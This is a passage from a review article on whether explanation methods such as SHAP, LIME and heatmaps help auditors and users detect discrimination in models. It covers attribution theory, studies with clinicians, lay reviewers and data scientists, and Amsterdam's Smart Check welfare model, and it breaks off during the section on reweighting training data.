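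Outcomes can be equal even when every decision depends on sex. Suppose a lender approves men who live north of a river and women who live south of it, and half of each sex live on each side. Half of the men and half of the women get loans, which satisfies statistical parity, but changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision. Sex gets an attribution of +0.25 for each approved applicant and −0.25 for each refused one. These values average to zero among both men and women, so the attribution disparity is also zero. An auditor would have to look at individual applicants' values to find the problem.

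A zero attribution for one individual is weak evidence too. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to women's scores in the first of two postcodes and subtracts 0.3 from women's scores in the second. Half of the applicants are women, and half of each sex live in each postcode. A woman in the first postcode gets an attribution of zero for sex, although she would score 0.1 lower as a man. This is because the Shapley formula averages the effect of being a woman in her own postcode (+0.1) with the average effect across both postcodes (−0.1). Women in the second postcode get −0.1, so an auditor who checked only a woman in the first would miss the bias.

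The sum of attribution disparities is more dependable than the disparities for individual inputs. The sum equals the gap in mean scores, and Begley and colleagues point out that a developer cannot shrink it without narrowing that gap. But an auditor can calculate the gap directly from the scores. Attributions add a breakdown of the gap by input, which depends on how the calculation treats correlated inputs.

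### Two versions of the Shapley value

The Shapley formula requires the expected score when only some inputs are known. The interventional version fills in the unknown inputs with values from the whole population, while the conditional version uses values only from people who share the known inputs. The two versions agree if the inputs are independent, but protected attributes are rarely independent of the other inputs.

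Suppose the lender drops the postcode, so that the score is 0.2 plus 0.5 for a stable job. The explanation covers two inputs, sex and job, and half of the applicants are women. As before, 80% of men and 40% of women have a stable job. For a woman without one, the calculation is:

| Known inputs | Expected score, interventional | Expected score, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Sex | 0.50 | 0.40 |
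| Job | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Sex and job | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| **Attribution of sex** | **0** | **−0.05** |
| **Attribution of job** | **−0.30** | **−0.25** |

In the conditional version, learning her sex first lowers the expected score by 0.10, because fewer women have stable jobs. Learning her sex after her job doesn't change the expected score. The average of the two changes is −0.05. Across all applicants, the interventional version assigns the whole gap of 0.20 to the job, while the conditional version assigns 0.10 to the job and 0.10 to sex.

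Both values are correct, but they answer different questions. The interventional value shows whether the rule uses sex, which matters most for direct discrimination. The conditional value shows whether knowing someone's sex helps to predict their score, so it can reveal that a rule works through proxies. However, it cannot distinguish an input the rule uses from one that is only correlated with it. If a rule gave every man 0.7 and every woman 0.3 regardless of their jobs, the conditional version would still attribute −0.05 of this woman's score to her job. The interventional version relies on the model's outputs for combinations of inputs that may not exist, such as a woman recorded as a husband, and these outputs can be arbitrary.

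Papers on fairness do not always distinguish between the versions. Begley and colleagues call the conditional version more natural but use the interventional one because it is more common. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* defines SHAP by the conditional formula but later criticizes the interventional one for splitting credit between protected attributes and their proxies. In the example above, the conditional formula is the one that splits the credit.

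An auditor could also give correlated inputs a joint attribution. Sex and job together get −0.30 in both versions, but the joint figure doesn't show which of them the rule uses. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for grouping. It proves that grouped attributions can represent some very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs that attributions to single inputs cannot.

### Impossibility theorems

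People often read an attribution as a prediction. If income has a large positive attribution, they expect a higher income to raise the score, and if its attribution is zero, they expect that income does not matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that neither inference is reliable in general.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one function per input, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem also makes two assumptions:

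- The input can take a continuous range of values around the person's own, and the baseline includes some values outside the small range that the user is asking about.
- The possible models include ones that combine any behaviour of interest within that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

Now suppose a user looks at the attribution and has to decide which of two behaviours the model has near this person, such as rising or falling with income. Call the probability of correctly recognising the first behaviour the specificity and that of correctly recognising the second the sensitivity, each for the least favourable model. Then, for any way of using the attribution,

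$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss gives 0.5 for both, so no use of the attribution is guaranteed to do better than guessing. The proof shows that for any local behaviour and any attribution value, some model has both. Suppose an applicant's score of 0.5 depends only on income, and a small raise would increase it. Income's attribution is +0.2 if the average score in the population is 0.3, zero if the average is 0.5, and −0.2 if it is 0.7. The raise would help the applicant equally in all three cases, but the attribution changes because it depends on the scores of people with quite different incomes.

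This is a worst-case result, and the methods might work better on real models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range. In almost every test, SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing at whether increasing an input would raise the output or whether the model was sensitive to that input. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the person's data, such as its slope, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, no method did much better than chance.

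The theorem does not cover a protected attribute recorded as yes or no, because such an input has no range of nearby values. It is more relevant to proxies such as income, age or distance from work. It also leaves several methods intact. For a linear model, attributions recover the behaviour exactly. For very small changes, the slope is enough. For larger changes, the user can simply query the model repeatedly. If the output cannot change faster than a rate $L$, then $n$ random queries within a distance $\delta$ can detect a change of size $\varepsilon$ with a sensitivity of

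$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^{n}$$

and no false alarms. With $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, five queries give a sensitivity of 92%. The cost rises steeply with the number of inputs that change together, and ten inputs need about 20,000 queries. To find out whether a model uses recorded sex for one applicant, an auditor needs only two queries, one for each value.

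Completeness partly causes these failures, but it also makes attributions add up to the outcome gap. SHAP can therefore account for a gap under the current model and still predict poorly what would happen if an applicant's income changed.

### Can an outside auditor certify fair reasoning?

In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a survey from May 2026, Popoola and Sheppard make the broader claim that explanations of a finished model are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness", and that better algorithms will not change this. Their proposition concerns methods that learn about a model only from its inputs and outputs. They argue that any such method gives the same explanations for some pair of models, one that reasons fairly and one that does not.

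Their proof must also assume that the cases the auditor submits differ from those on which the developer uses the model. It fails without this assumption because Popoola and Sheppard define fair reasoning by how explanations are distributed among people with the same relevant inputs. If two models had the same explanation for every real applicant, both would be fair or both unfair by definition.

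The concern is still practical. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) showed that a developer can make a discriminatory model look fair in its explanations. The survey's introduction describes this result as a proof that no post-hoc method satisfying certain axioms can reliably tell fair models from unfair ones, but a later passage says, more accurately, that the paper constructed specific examples and did not prove a universal theorem. The paper also proposed modified explanations that are significantly more robust, so it does not show that the problem is unfixable.

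One reply is to give auditors fuller access. With a random sample of real applications and the decisions that followed, an auditor can measure the outcome gap directly instead of relying on the model's behaviour in invented cases. To check whether the model judged men and women on the same grounds, the auditor also needs the model's weights or an interpretable model. Popoola and Sheppard judge that interpretable models can fully meet four of their five requirements for fair explanations and partly meet the fifth, that every group can understand and act on the explanations. But a readable rule, like the lender's, can still produce a large outcome gap.

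Even full access cannot show what job an applicant would have had as a member of the other sex, which depends on causal assumptions.

### Planted signals in images

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately trained models with a flaw to test whether explanations can reveal it. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. None of these is a protected attribute, but a model that relies on a hospital tag resembles one that relies on a proxy for one.

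They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to images that the model had put in other classes moved more than 85% of them into the chosen class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. They then compared each model's attribution maps with an ideal map that highlights only the signal. The table shows the similarity for images with the tag, where 1 means identical. The first number in each cell is for models that relied on the tag, and the second is for models that ignored it:

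| Attribution method | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the model used it, but often almost as strongly when the model did not. On the dog photographs, the gradient maps matched the ideal map slightly better for the models that did not use the tag. An auditor who saw such a map could easily conclude that a sound model was relying on the tag.

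These tests also gave the methods images that contained the tag. An auditor who did not know about the tag might look only at ordinary images, and the maps for those gave no clear warning. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone looking for it. TCAV, which measures how much a model depends on a concept the user supplies, was less prone to false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes, but the user had to think of testing for them.

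Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a model. People who had no warning about possible signals gave flawed models a median rating of 4 with predictions alone and 3 with each type of explanation. The explanations lowered their confidence but did not lead them to reject the models. Among people who were warned, only those using TCAV rejected the flawed models, with a median rating of 2.

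The results are only partly encouraging for detecting discrimination. Auditors already know to look for sex and race, which is the easier task, but they may not know which inputs act as proxies. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare how well different types of explanation detect unknown signals and argues, more optimistically, that some may be effective.

### Are explanations less accurate for some groups?

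If explanations are less accurate for women, a doctor or loan officer who relies on them will make more mistakes about women, even if the model itself is fair. Evidence that the accuracy of explanations differs between groups comes from two papers published in 2022. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard instead cite Begley and colleagues, who they say found less accurate and less stable explanations for minority patients. But Begley and colleagues used the Adult and COMPAS datasets, which contain no patients, and did not measure the accuracy of explanations by group.

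Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured fidelity, or how closely a simple explanation model reproduces the decisions of the model it explains. For neural networks explained with LIME, which fits a simple model around each person, the differences between groups, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset and attribute | Agreement with the model's decisions | Average error |
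|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 20.6 | 0.8 |
| Law school, race | 12.2 | 3.8 |
| Intensive care, sex | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Recidivism, race | 2.4 | 1.1 |

The second column matters because of a theorem in the same paper. Write the explanation's output as the model's output plus an error, $E(x) = B(x) + e(x)$, and take averages within each group. Then

$$\text{gap}(E) - \text{gap}(B) = \bar e_{\text{men}} - \bar e_{\text{women}}$$

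An explanation therefore misstates the outcome gap by exactly the difference in average error between the groups. On Adult, the explanations matched the network's decisions far more often for one sex than for the other, but they misstated the gap in mean scores by only about 0.8 points. This can happen if errors in opposite directions offset each other, or if small errors push scores across the cutoff. An auditor could use these explanations to estimate the gap, but an applicant in the group with less accurate explanations would have good reason to distrust them.

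The differences were smaller for logistic regression, with a gap of 2.4 points in agreement on the Adult dataset. SHAP had no gap when it used every input, because its attributions add up to the model's output by construction. Gaps appeared when Balagopalan and colleagues restricted the explanations to fewer inputs, as people often do to keep them readable.

Attempts to reduce the gaps had mixed results. Retraining LIME's simple models with more weight on the cases they got wrong narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups before fitting an explanatory decision tree mostly did not help. In the intensive care data, using only ten inputs that contained little information about sex cut the differences in agreement to at most 0.6 points, but some differences remained in how well the explanations ranked patients.

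In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods on three datasets, using logistic regression and neural networks. They measured whether the explanations identified the inputs that mattered, how many inputs each explanation used, and whether it stayed the same after small changes to the data or when recalculated. Of 162 comparisons between groups, 30 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 8 at the 5% level, so some of the differences are probably real. But each comparison used only five splits of the data, so the other 132 are weak evidence that the groups received equally good explanations.

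Integrated gradients differed between groups in 33% of comparisons and SHAP in 30%, the highest rates of the six methods. SHAP had a perfect result in Balagopalan and colleagues' paper because they tested whether an explanation reproduces the model's output, which completeness guarantees. Completeness does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same after small changes to every input outside the explanation's top five, which was one of Dai and colleagues' tests.

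Popoola and Sheppard argue that minority groups get less accurate explanations because the data contain fewer similar people, but Balagopalan and colleagues found that the group with the least accurate explanations was not always the minority. Developers therefore need to measure the fidelity of explanations for each group instead of inferring it from the group's size.

### Recent tests on language models

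Newer tests confirm that the choice of method matters. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) tested attribution methods on artificial sequences of full stops and commas and on English sentences, and found that the attributions systematically favoured certain words and positions. Newer models did not necessarily show less of this bias. A difference between the attributions of two names could therefore partly reflect where the names appear in a CV.

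Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough recent test in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*. They measured the bias of hate speech classifiers directly on each comment by replacing words for one race, gender or religion with words for another and recording how much the predicted probability changed. They then checked whether 16 variants of attribution methods gave more weight to identity words in the comments where this change was large.

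Some did so reliably. The best variants either deleted the word and measured the effect or used the size of the gradient without its sign. One test on 4,000 predictions by Qwen3-4B, a small language model, flagged the half with the largest gradients on racial words. Swapping those words changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the flagged half and 0.09 points in the other half. When asked to judge whether its own predictions were biased, the model flagged only 86, and these were less biased on average than the rest.

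Attributions were much worse for choosing among models. Wang and colleagues tried to rank ordinary and debiased versions of the classifiers by fairness. Swapping words in a validation set ranked the language models perfectly. No attribution method consistently did as well, and attributions often took more computation. One likely reason is that debiasing changes how a model's attributions behave, so the same value can mean different things in two models. Neither approach predicted group differences in error rates better than chance, so a developer who cares about those differences has to measure them directly.

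Wang and colleagues also examined models they had trained to give less weight to identity words. The gradient and deletion methods mostly still identified the biased predictions. Methods based on attention, the weights a language model uses to combine information from different words, became much less effective, especially when the training had also used attention. An auditor should therefore use a different explanation method from the one the developer trained against. Even then, these tests cover only a model's response to identity words, so a classifier that penalised a dialect spoken mainly by one group could pass them all.

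## Studies of people who use explanations

An explanation reduces discrimination only if someone reads it correctly and acts on it. The reader might be a doctor, a recruiter, a loan officer or the data scientist who built the model. Few researchers test explanations on people, but several have planted a known bias and compared the decisions of people who saw an explanation with those of people who did not.

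### Clinicians and a biased X-ray model

The best evidence on professionals comes from a randomized study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan, published in *JAMA* in 2023. As The Hospitalist reports, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part online. They reviewed cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

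The clinicians assessed the first two cases without AI, and their accuracy was 73%. For the next six, they saw a model's predictions. According to Miliard, in *JAMA research*, three of these cases used a standard model and three used a systematically biased one. Of the clinicians, 226 also saw a heatmap marking the areas of the X-ray that the model had relied on most. The other 231 saw only the predictions.

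The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one of the biased models, which gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. The researchers had trained it to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its heatmaps therefore highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density. Jabbour had expected clinicians to notice this and disregard the predictions. The table shows how accuracy changed from the unaided level, in percentage points:

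| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased models lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 points. Heatmaps recovered only 2.2 of those points, and Jabbour and colleagues concluded that they did not mitigate the harm. Heatmaps helped almost as much with the standard model (1.5 points). If clinicians had been using them to recognise a bad model, the benefit should have been much larger with the biased models. The biased models reduced accuracy mostly by leading clinicians to diagnose diseases that patients did not have (a loss of specificity). With a model that treats old age as a sign of pneumonia, these false diagnoses would mainly affect older patients.

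The study measured accuracy, not the gap between age groups, so the effect on that gap is an inference. It was also an online survey with no real patients at risk, and the clinicians were younger than average. Each saw only three biased predictions, which gave them little practice at recognising a bad heatmap. The reader also has to interpret the heatmap, inferring from a bright patch over the collarbone that the model is estimating age.

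Heatmaps may add little even when the model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with both predictions and heatmaps, but the last increase was not statistically significant. Only eight of the review's studies received a low risk-of-bias rating for their methods, so there is little reliable evidence on whether explanations help clinicians.

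### Reviewers who see gendered words

Clinicians can at least check a model's output against their own expertise. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested 600 laypeople on a task closer to recruitment. Participants read 14 short biographies, each with a model's recommendation, and decided whether the person was a professor or a teacher. Six of the recommendations were wrong, all in ways that matched gender stereotypes. The model labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

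The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first saw no explanation. The second saw highlighted words from a model that used only task-related vocabulary, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The third saw highlighted words from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "husband", "wife" and pronouns. The two models gave the same recommendation for every biography, so only the explanations differed.

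| | No explanation | Task-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Fairness rating, from 1 to 5 | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gender gap in professors labelled as teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 57%. But participants who saw gendered words rated the system one point less fair. They also overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw task-related words, according to Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?*, but the additional overrides were no more accurate.

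The gap could halve without any gain in accuracy because of how the researchers chose the biographies. Suppose a participant overrides a share $r$ of the recommendations at random. The model labelled three of the four women professors as teachers, but none of the three men professors. The gender gap in professors labelled as teachers is then

$$\frac{3(1-r)+r}{4} - r = 0.75 - 1.5r$$

If people override recommendations at random, the gap falls from 75 points when they never override to zero when they override half the time, so overriding 4.5 percentage points more often narrows it by almost 7 points without any skill in choosing which recommendations to override. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that people corrected unfair recommendations. Schoeffer and colleagues also attribute the smaller gap to a shift in the types of error, since participants mislabelled fewer women professors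 but more men professors.

More worryingly, participants shown task-related words accepted more recommendations, and the gap grew wider than with no explanation. An employer who removed gendered words from a model could get the same result. Reviewers would see only relevant words, rate the system as fairer and scrutinise it less, even if its recommendations were as stereotyped as before.

The participants had little at stake because their bonus was 5 pence per correct answer, and the researchers had chosen biographies that were hard to classify. The researchers also left out errors that go against the stereotype, which a real model would sometimes make. Trained recruiters might be better at telling good recommendations from bad ones, but this experiment cannot show whether they are.

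### When the explanation shows only a proxy

Few lenders would give a model the applicant's sex, so a more realistic explanation would show only proxies for it. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023) compared the two situations with 350 participants in the US, who predicted whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications came from the lending website Prosper, but the researchers added an invented gender to each and made late repayment more common among women. Some participants worked with a model that used gender, and others with one that used the applicant's college and had learned to count women's colleges against applicants.

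The procedure was:

1. Each participant judged ten applicants with the help of the model's predictions. The model predicted on-time repayment for three of the five men and two of the five women. For 206 participants, a bar chart also showed how much each input had raised or lowered the prediction.
2. All participants rated the system's fairness and then read that its approval rate for women was only about 65% of the rate for men. Some of those who saw colleges also learned which colleges were associated with women.
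3. They judged ten more applicants and rated the system again.

Goyal and colleagues measured the fairness of decisions by dividing the participant's approval rate for women by the rate for men. The significant effects on this ratio and on perceived fairness were:

| Comparison | Model that used gender | Model that used college |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation, compared with none | Perceived fairness fell, and so did the ratio | Only the ratio fell |
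| Disclosure without an explanation | No change | Perceived fairness fell, but only if participants learned about the colleges |
| Disclosure added to an explanation | No change | Perceived fairness fell and the ratio rose |
| Explanation and disclosure, compared with neither | Perceived fairness fell | Perceived fairness fell |

Explanations helped participants notice the bias when the chart listed gender, but not when it listed only the college. In both cases, the explanations made decisions less fair, because participants approved fewer women. Participants who could see that the model was biased still followed it more closely.

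Participants' written comments suggest how this happened. They relied on their own impressions of a college when they had no chart, but adopted the model's assessment when they saw one. Some who saw a chart wrote that applicants from women's colleges had not gone to a good college. Others counted the negative bars, including the one for gender. After reading about the bias, one participant wrote that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

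Accuracy rose when participants saw explanations, but this was partly a result of the data. Women in the data repaid on time less often, so approving fewer of them tends to raise accuracy. The model learned its bias from the same data, so accuracy is a poor measure of whether people made better decisions.

The experiment's most encouraging result is that participants who had a chart and learned about the bias approved more women, while accuracy fell by only about 1% with the college model. Every participant received some form of disclosure, so practice or the questions about fairness might also have changed their behaviour. These seem unlikely to be the main cause, because people without charts who learned only about the overall bias did not change their decisions.

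The last row of the table shows that people who had both an explanation and a disclosure made decisions about as fair as people who had neither, so the disclosure mostly reversed the loss of fairness that the explanation had caused. Goyal and colleagues recommend the combination for helping people notice indirect bias, but did not find that it made decisions fairer. In every condition, though, people's decisions were fairer than those of the model alone.

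It is unclear why showing gender made people more likely to agree with the model here, but more likely to override it in Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment. People may think gender could predict repayment, while a pronoun is obviously irrelevant to whether someone is a professor. The several legitimate inputs in the bar chart may also have given people other reasons to agree. *Beyond XAI* argues that simplified tasks like these make it hard to judge how explanations would help people in real work, and the conflicting results of two such similar experiments support that view.

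Both experiments used logistic regression, whose weights can be read directly, so the explanations were accurate. Reviewers of more complex models may also have to deal with explanations that are less accurate for some groups.

### Perceived fairness and over-reliance

Fairness ratings are a poor substitute for measuring decisions. Participants in Schoeffer and colleagues' study rated two systems a point apart although the recommendations were identical. Participants in Goyal and colleagues' study did not notice a bias that reached the decisions through a proxy. In both experiments, ratings fell when the explanation showed something connected with gender, whether or not decisions improved.

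Ratings do affect behaviour. In Schoeffer and colleagues' experiment, participants who gave the lowest ratings overrode 52% of recommendations, compared with 31% for those who gave the highest. But among people who saw gendered words, lower ratings went with more helpful and more harmful overrides in the same proportion, so distrust did not make them better at choosing when to disagree with the system.

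People's views on whether a model should use an input also depend on what they know about it. Schoeffer and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their minds about sensitive inputs after learning that leaving them out can harm disadvantaged groups, or that including them can equalise error rates. A rating based on a list of inputs may therefore reflect the assumption that a model is fair if it ignores the protected attribute. A company could exploit this assumption by choosing an explanation that hides the attribute, which would raise ratings and reduce overrides while the model's recommendations stayed the same.

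Explanations can also increase trust even when they contain no information. Schoeffer and colleagues describe an experiment by Eiband and colleagues in which people who saw placebo explanations, which said nothing about the system, trusted it about as much as people who saw real ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) reports that explanations have often failed to help people accept good advice and reject bad advice, and that many studies found they made people worse at this. Where explanations did improve accuracy, it is often unclear whether people reasoned better or just followed a good model more closely. Following a biased model more closely would increase discrimination. Goyal and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants continued to make less fair decisions after they no longer saw the model's output and explanations.

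### A dashboard that shows the gap itself

People may do better if they see the outcome gap directly. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, developed a dashboard called FairAware with human resources (HR) staff and tested it on 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers. It shows the results of a system that suggests vacancies to 10,000 simulated candidates. The researchers had built in biases by age, gender and language fluency, so they knew which biases participants could find.

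For each group, the dashboard shows four measures:

- the difference between the group's suggestion rate and the average;
- the ratio of the group's rate to that of the most favoured group;
- how often similar candidates got the same result;
- how often changing a protected attribute would change the result.

It combines these into one score, with weights that the user can adjust. A separate page graphs how the inputs relate to one another, to help users find the cause of a gap.

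After a short tutorial, 42 of the 70 participants correctly named the most disadvantaged group for an attribute of their choice. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically writing "gender" instead of "female". The other 14 were wrong, but only four of them named the wrong group, and most of the rest were too vague. This is a good result for people who had just learned about the measures. HR employees did no better than job seekers.

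Participants did not need to understand the measures to succeed. On a test of how the dashboard worked, the median score was 39.6% before the tasks and 43.2% afterwards, and neither score predicted who found the right group. Time spent on the task did, although this may partly reflect effort. The dashboard's front page listed the worst-scoring groups, so participants could often find the answer there.

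Finding the cause of the gap was harder. Only 10 of the 70 people used the graph of inputs for its intended task. Seven called it the most helpful page, but only two of them had used it for that task. Confidence also did not predict understanding well. How well people thought they understood the dashboard correlated more strongly with their familiarity with fairness measures (0.51) than with their test scores (0.26). Verheyden and colleagues therefore suggest adding short quiz questions to such tools, so that a confident user who has misread a measure finds out before making decisions.

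The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether people would have found the same groups with attributions or with a plain table of suggestion rates. Participants used the dashboard in a single session, on invented data, and their answers had no consequences. Still, the results suggest a sensible division of labour: non-experts look for gaps, and people with more training investigate the causes.

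### Data scientists who trust the charts

Training alone does not solve the problem. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists using two popular tools. One displays the curves of an additive model, and the other calculates SHAP attributions. The researchers first observed 11 data scientists at a large technology company exploring a model trained on a version of the Adult dataset with planted flaws. For example, the researchers had changed the recorded age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age, which made predicted income jump at 38.

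The charts showed this jump clearly, but only 4 of the 11 participants questioned it. One participant said that age 38 seemed to have the strongest positive influence on income and decided this made sense. Three noticed that two inputs contained the same information about education, and one noticed that a category of employer appeared under three names. Participants found an average of 2.5 of the six issues, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

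Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Some saw the real charts, while others saw charts with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared most important. The altered charts made people less confident that the model was reasonable, but not significantly less willing to deploy it. Across all conditions, about two thirds rated the model ready for deployment. Many relied on intuition or on the model's accuracy, and some made up stories to explain what the charts showed.

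One participant who saw the real SHAP charts concluded from the top inputs that ethnicity and gender bias had little effect on the model. Another, who saw the same charts, asked whether a lender should favour married applicants, since marital status was the strongest predictor. Marital status carries information about sex in the Adult data, so only the second participant was asking about a likely proxy.

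People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately and found the task less demanding than people who used SHAP. They were also more sceptical of the model when the charts were altered. This supports using interpretable models, although the two tools explained different models and drew their charts differently.

The planted flaws were errors in the data, not cases of discrimination, and the survey participants could not run their own analyses. A specialist with more time and a specific question about sex or race might therefore do better. However, Kaur et al. (2024) write that several later studies also found that people misuse and over-trust these tools.

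### Explanations inside organisations

In experiments, researchers give people an explanation and ask them to use it, but many organisations have no such routine. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of interview and survey research, found that in several studies published before 2022, team members improvised their work on interpretability without clear guidance or support. Practitioners often looked into bias only after outsiders had reported it. The review also found that many specialists in AI fairness have since set up dedicated procedures to test for unequal outcomes.

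Recent interviews suggest that practice is still uneven. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), one participant used tools such as LIME and SHAP to see which inputs affected decisions, but mentioned better accuracy as the benefit. Several others had no formal method for promoting fairness, and one of them only looked at the data. Interviews capture what people remember and are willing to report, so they cannot establish how common each practice is or whether it reduced any outcome gap.

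Participants in *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025) said that testing for bias was usually informal and depended on the interest of individual employees. Some had no explanations of their organisation's models. Staff at another organisation had explanations of its user-facing models, but the organisation did not share them with users, who therefore could not question the reasons behind a result.

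## Case studies in lending, welfare and health care

Amsterdam took a more formal approach than the organisations in those interviews. In 2019, its welfare department began designing Smart Check, a model that flags benefit applications likely to contain errors. The city chose an interpretable model, compared its errors between groups, corrected the training data and ran a live pilot. The city also gave journalists the model and ran their tests on its own records, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes, so the case is unusually well documented.

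### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can pass the application to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025, republished from MIT Technology Review). The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening, flag fewer people and find more of the real errors. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the city aimed to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much has to pay it back.

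The model was an explainable boosting machine, a kind of additive model. It used 15 inputs, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file, and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. The city left out gender and nationality and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. It dropped age and some other inputs after criticism from the Participation Council, an advisory committee that includes benefit recipients. The council still opposed the project, arguing that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

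Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in the training data, which came from 3,400 earlier investigations. The city admitted that the label "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation. More than half of the training records had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

### Errors of the first model

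Before the launch, the city ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
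| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The city judged fairness by the false positive share (second row) because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By this measure, non-Dutch applicants were 29% more likely to be wrongly flagged. By the false positive rate (third row), which is part of equalized odds, they were 70% more likely. The last row shows the opposite disparity, with flags more often wrong for Dutch applicants.

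The city's measure also allows a larger gap than its name suggests. If $p$ is the share of a group whose applications do need investigation, then

$$\text{false positive share} = \text{false positive rate}\times(1-p)$$

The figures in the table imply that $p$ was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. At those base rates, even a model with equal false positive shares would flag non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong about 31% more often than Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong. The base rates depend on investigators' judgements, so bias in those judgements would affect every row except the first.

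The model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they launch a model. The caseworkers, by contrast, wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often.

### Reweighting the training data

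The city's data scientists responded by reweighting the training records. Among applications that had needed investigation, they gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western one. They did the reverse for the remaining applications.

In the standard version of this technique, the weights remove any association between group and label. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of Western and non-Western applicants, and 40% of the Western applicants and 60% of the non-Western applicants are labelled "investigation-worthy". Weights of 1.25 for the Western applicants with the label and 0.83 for the non-Western applicants with it bring both groups to 50%. The model is then less likely to use an input only because it is a proxy for nationality.

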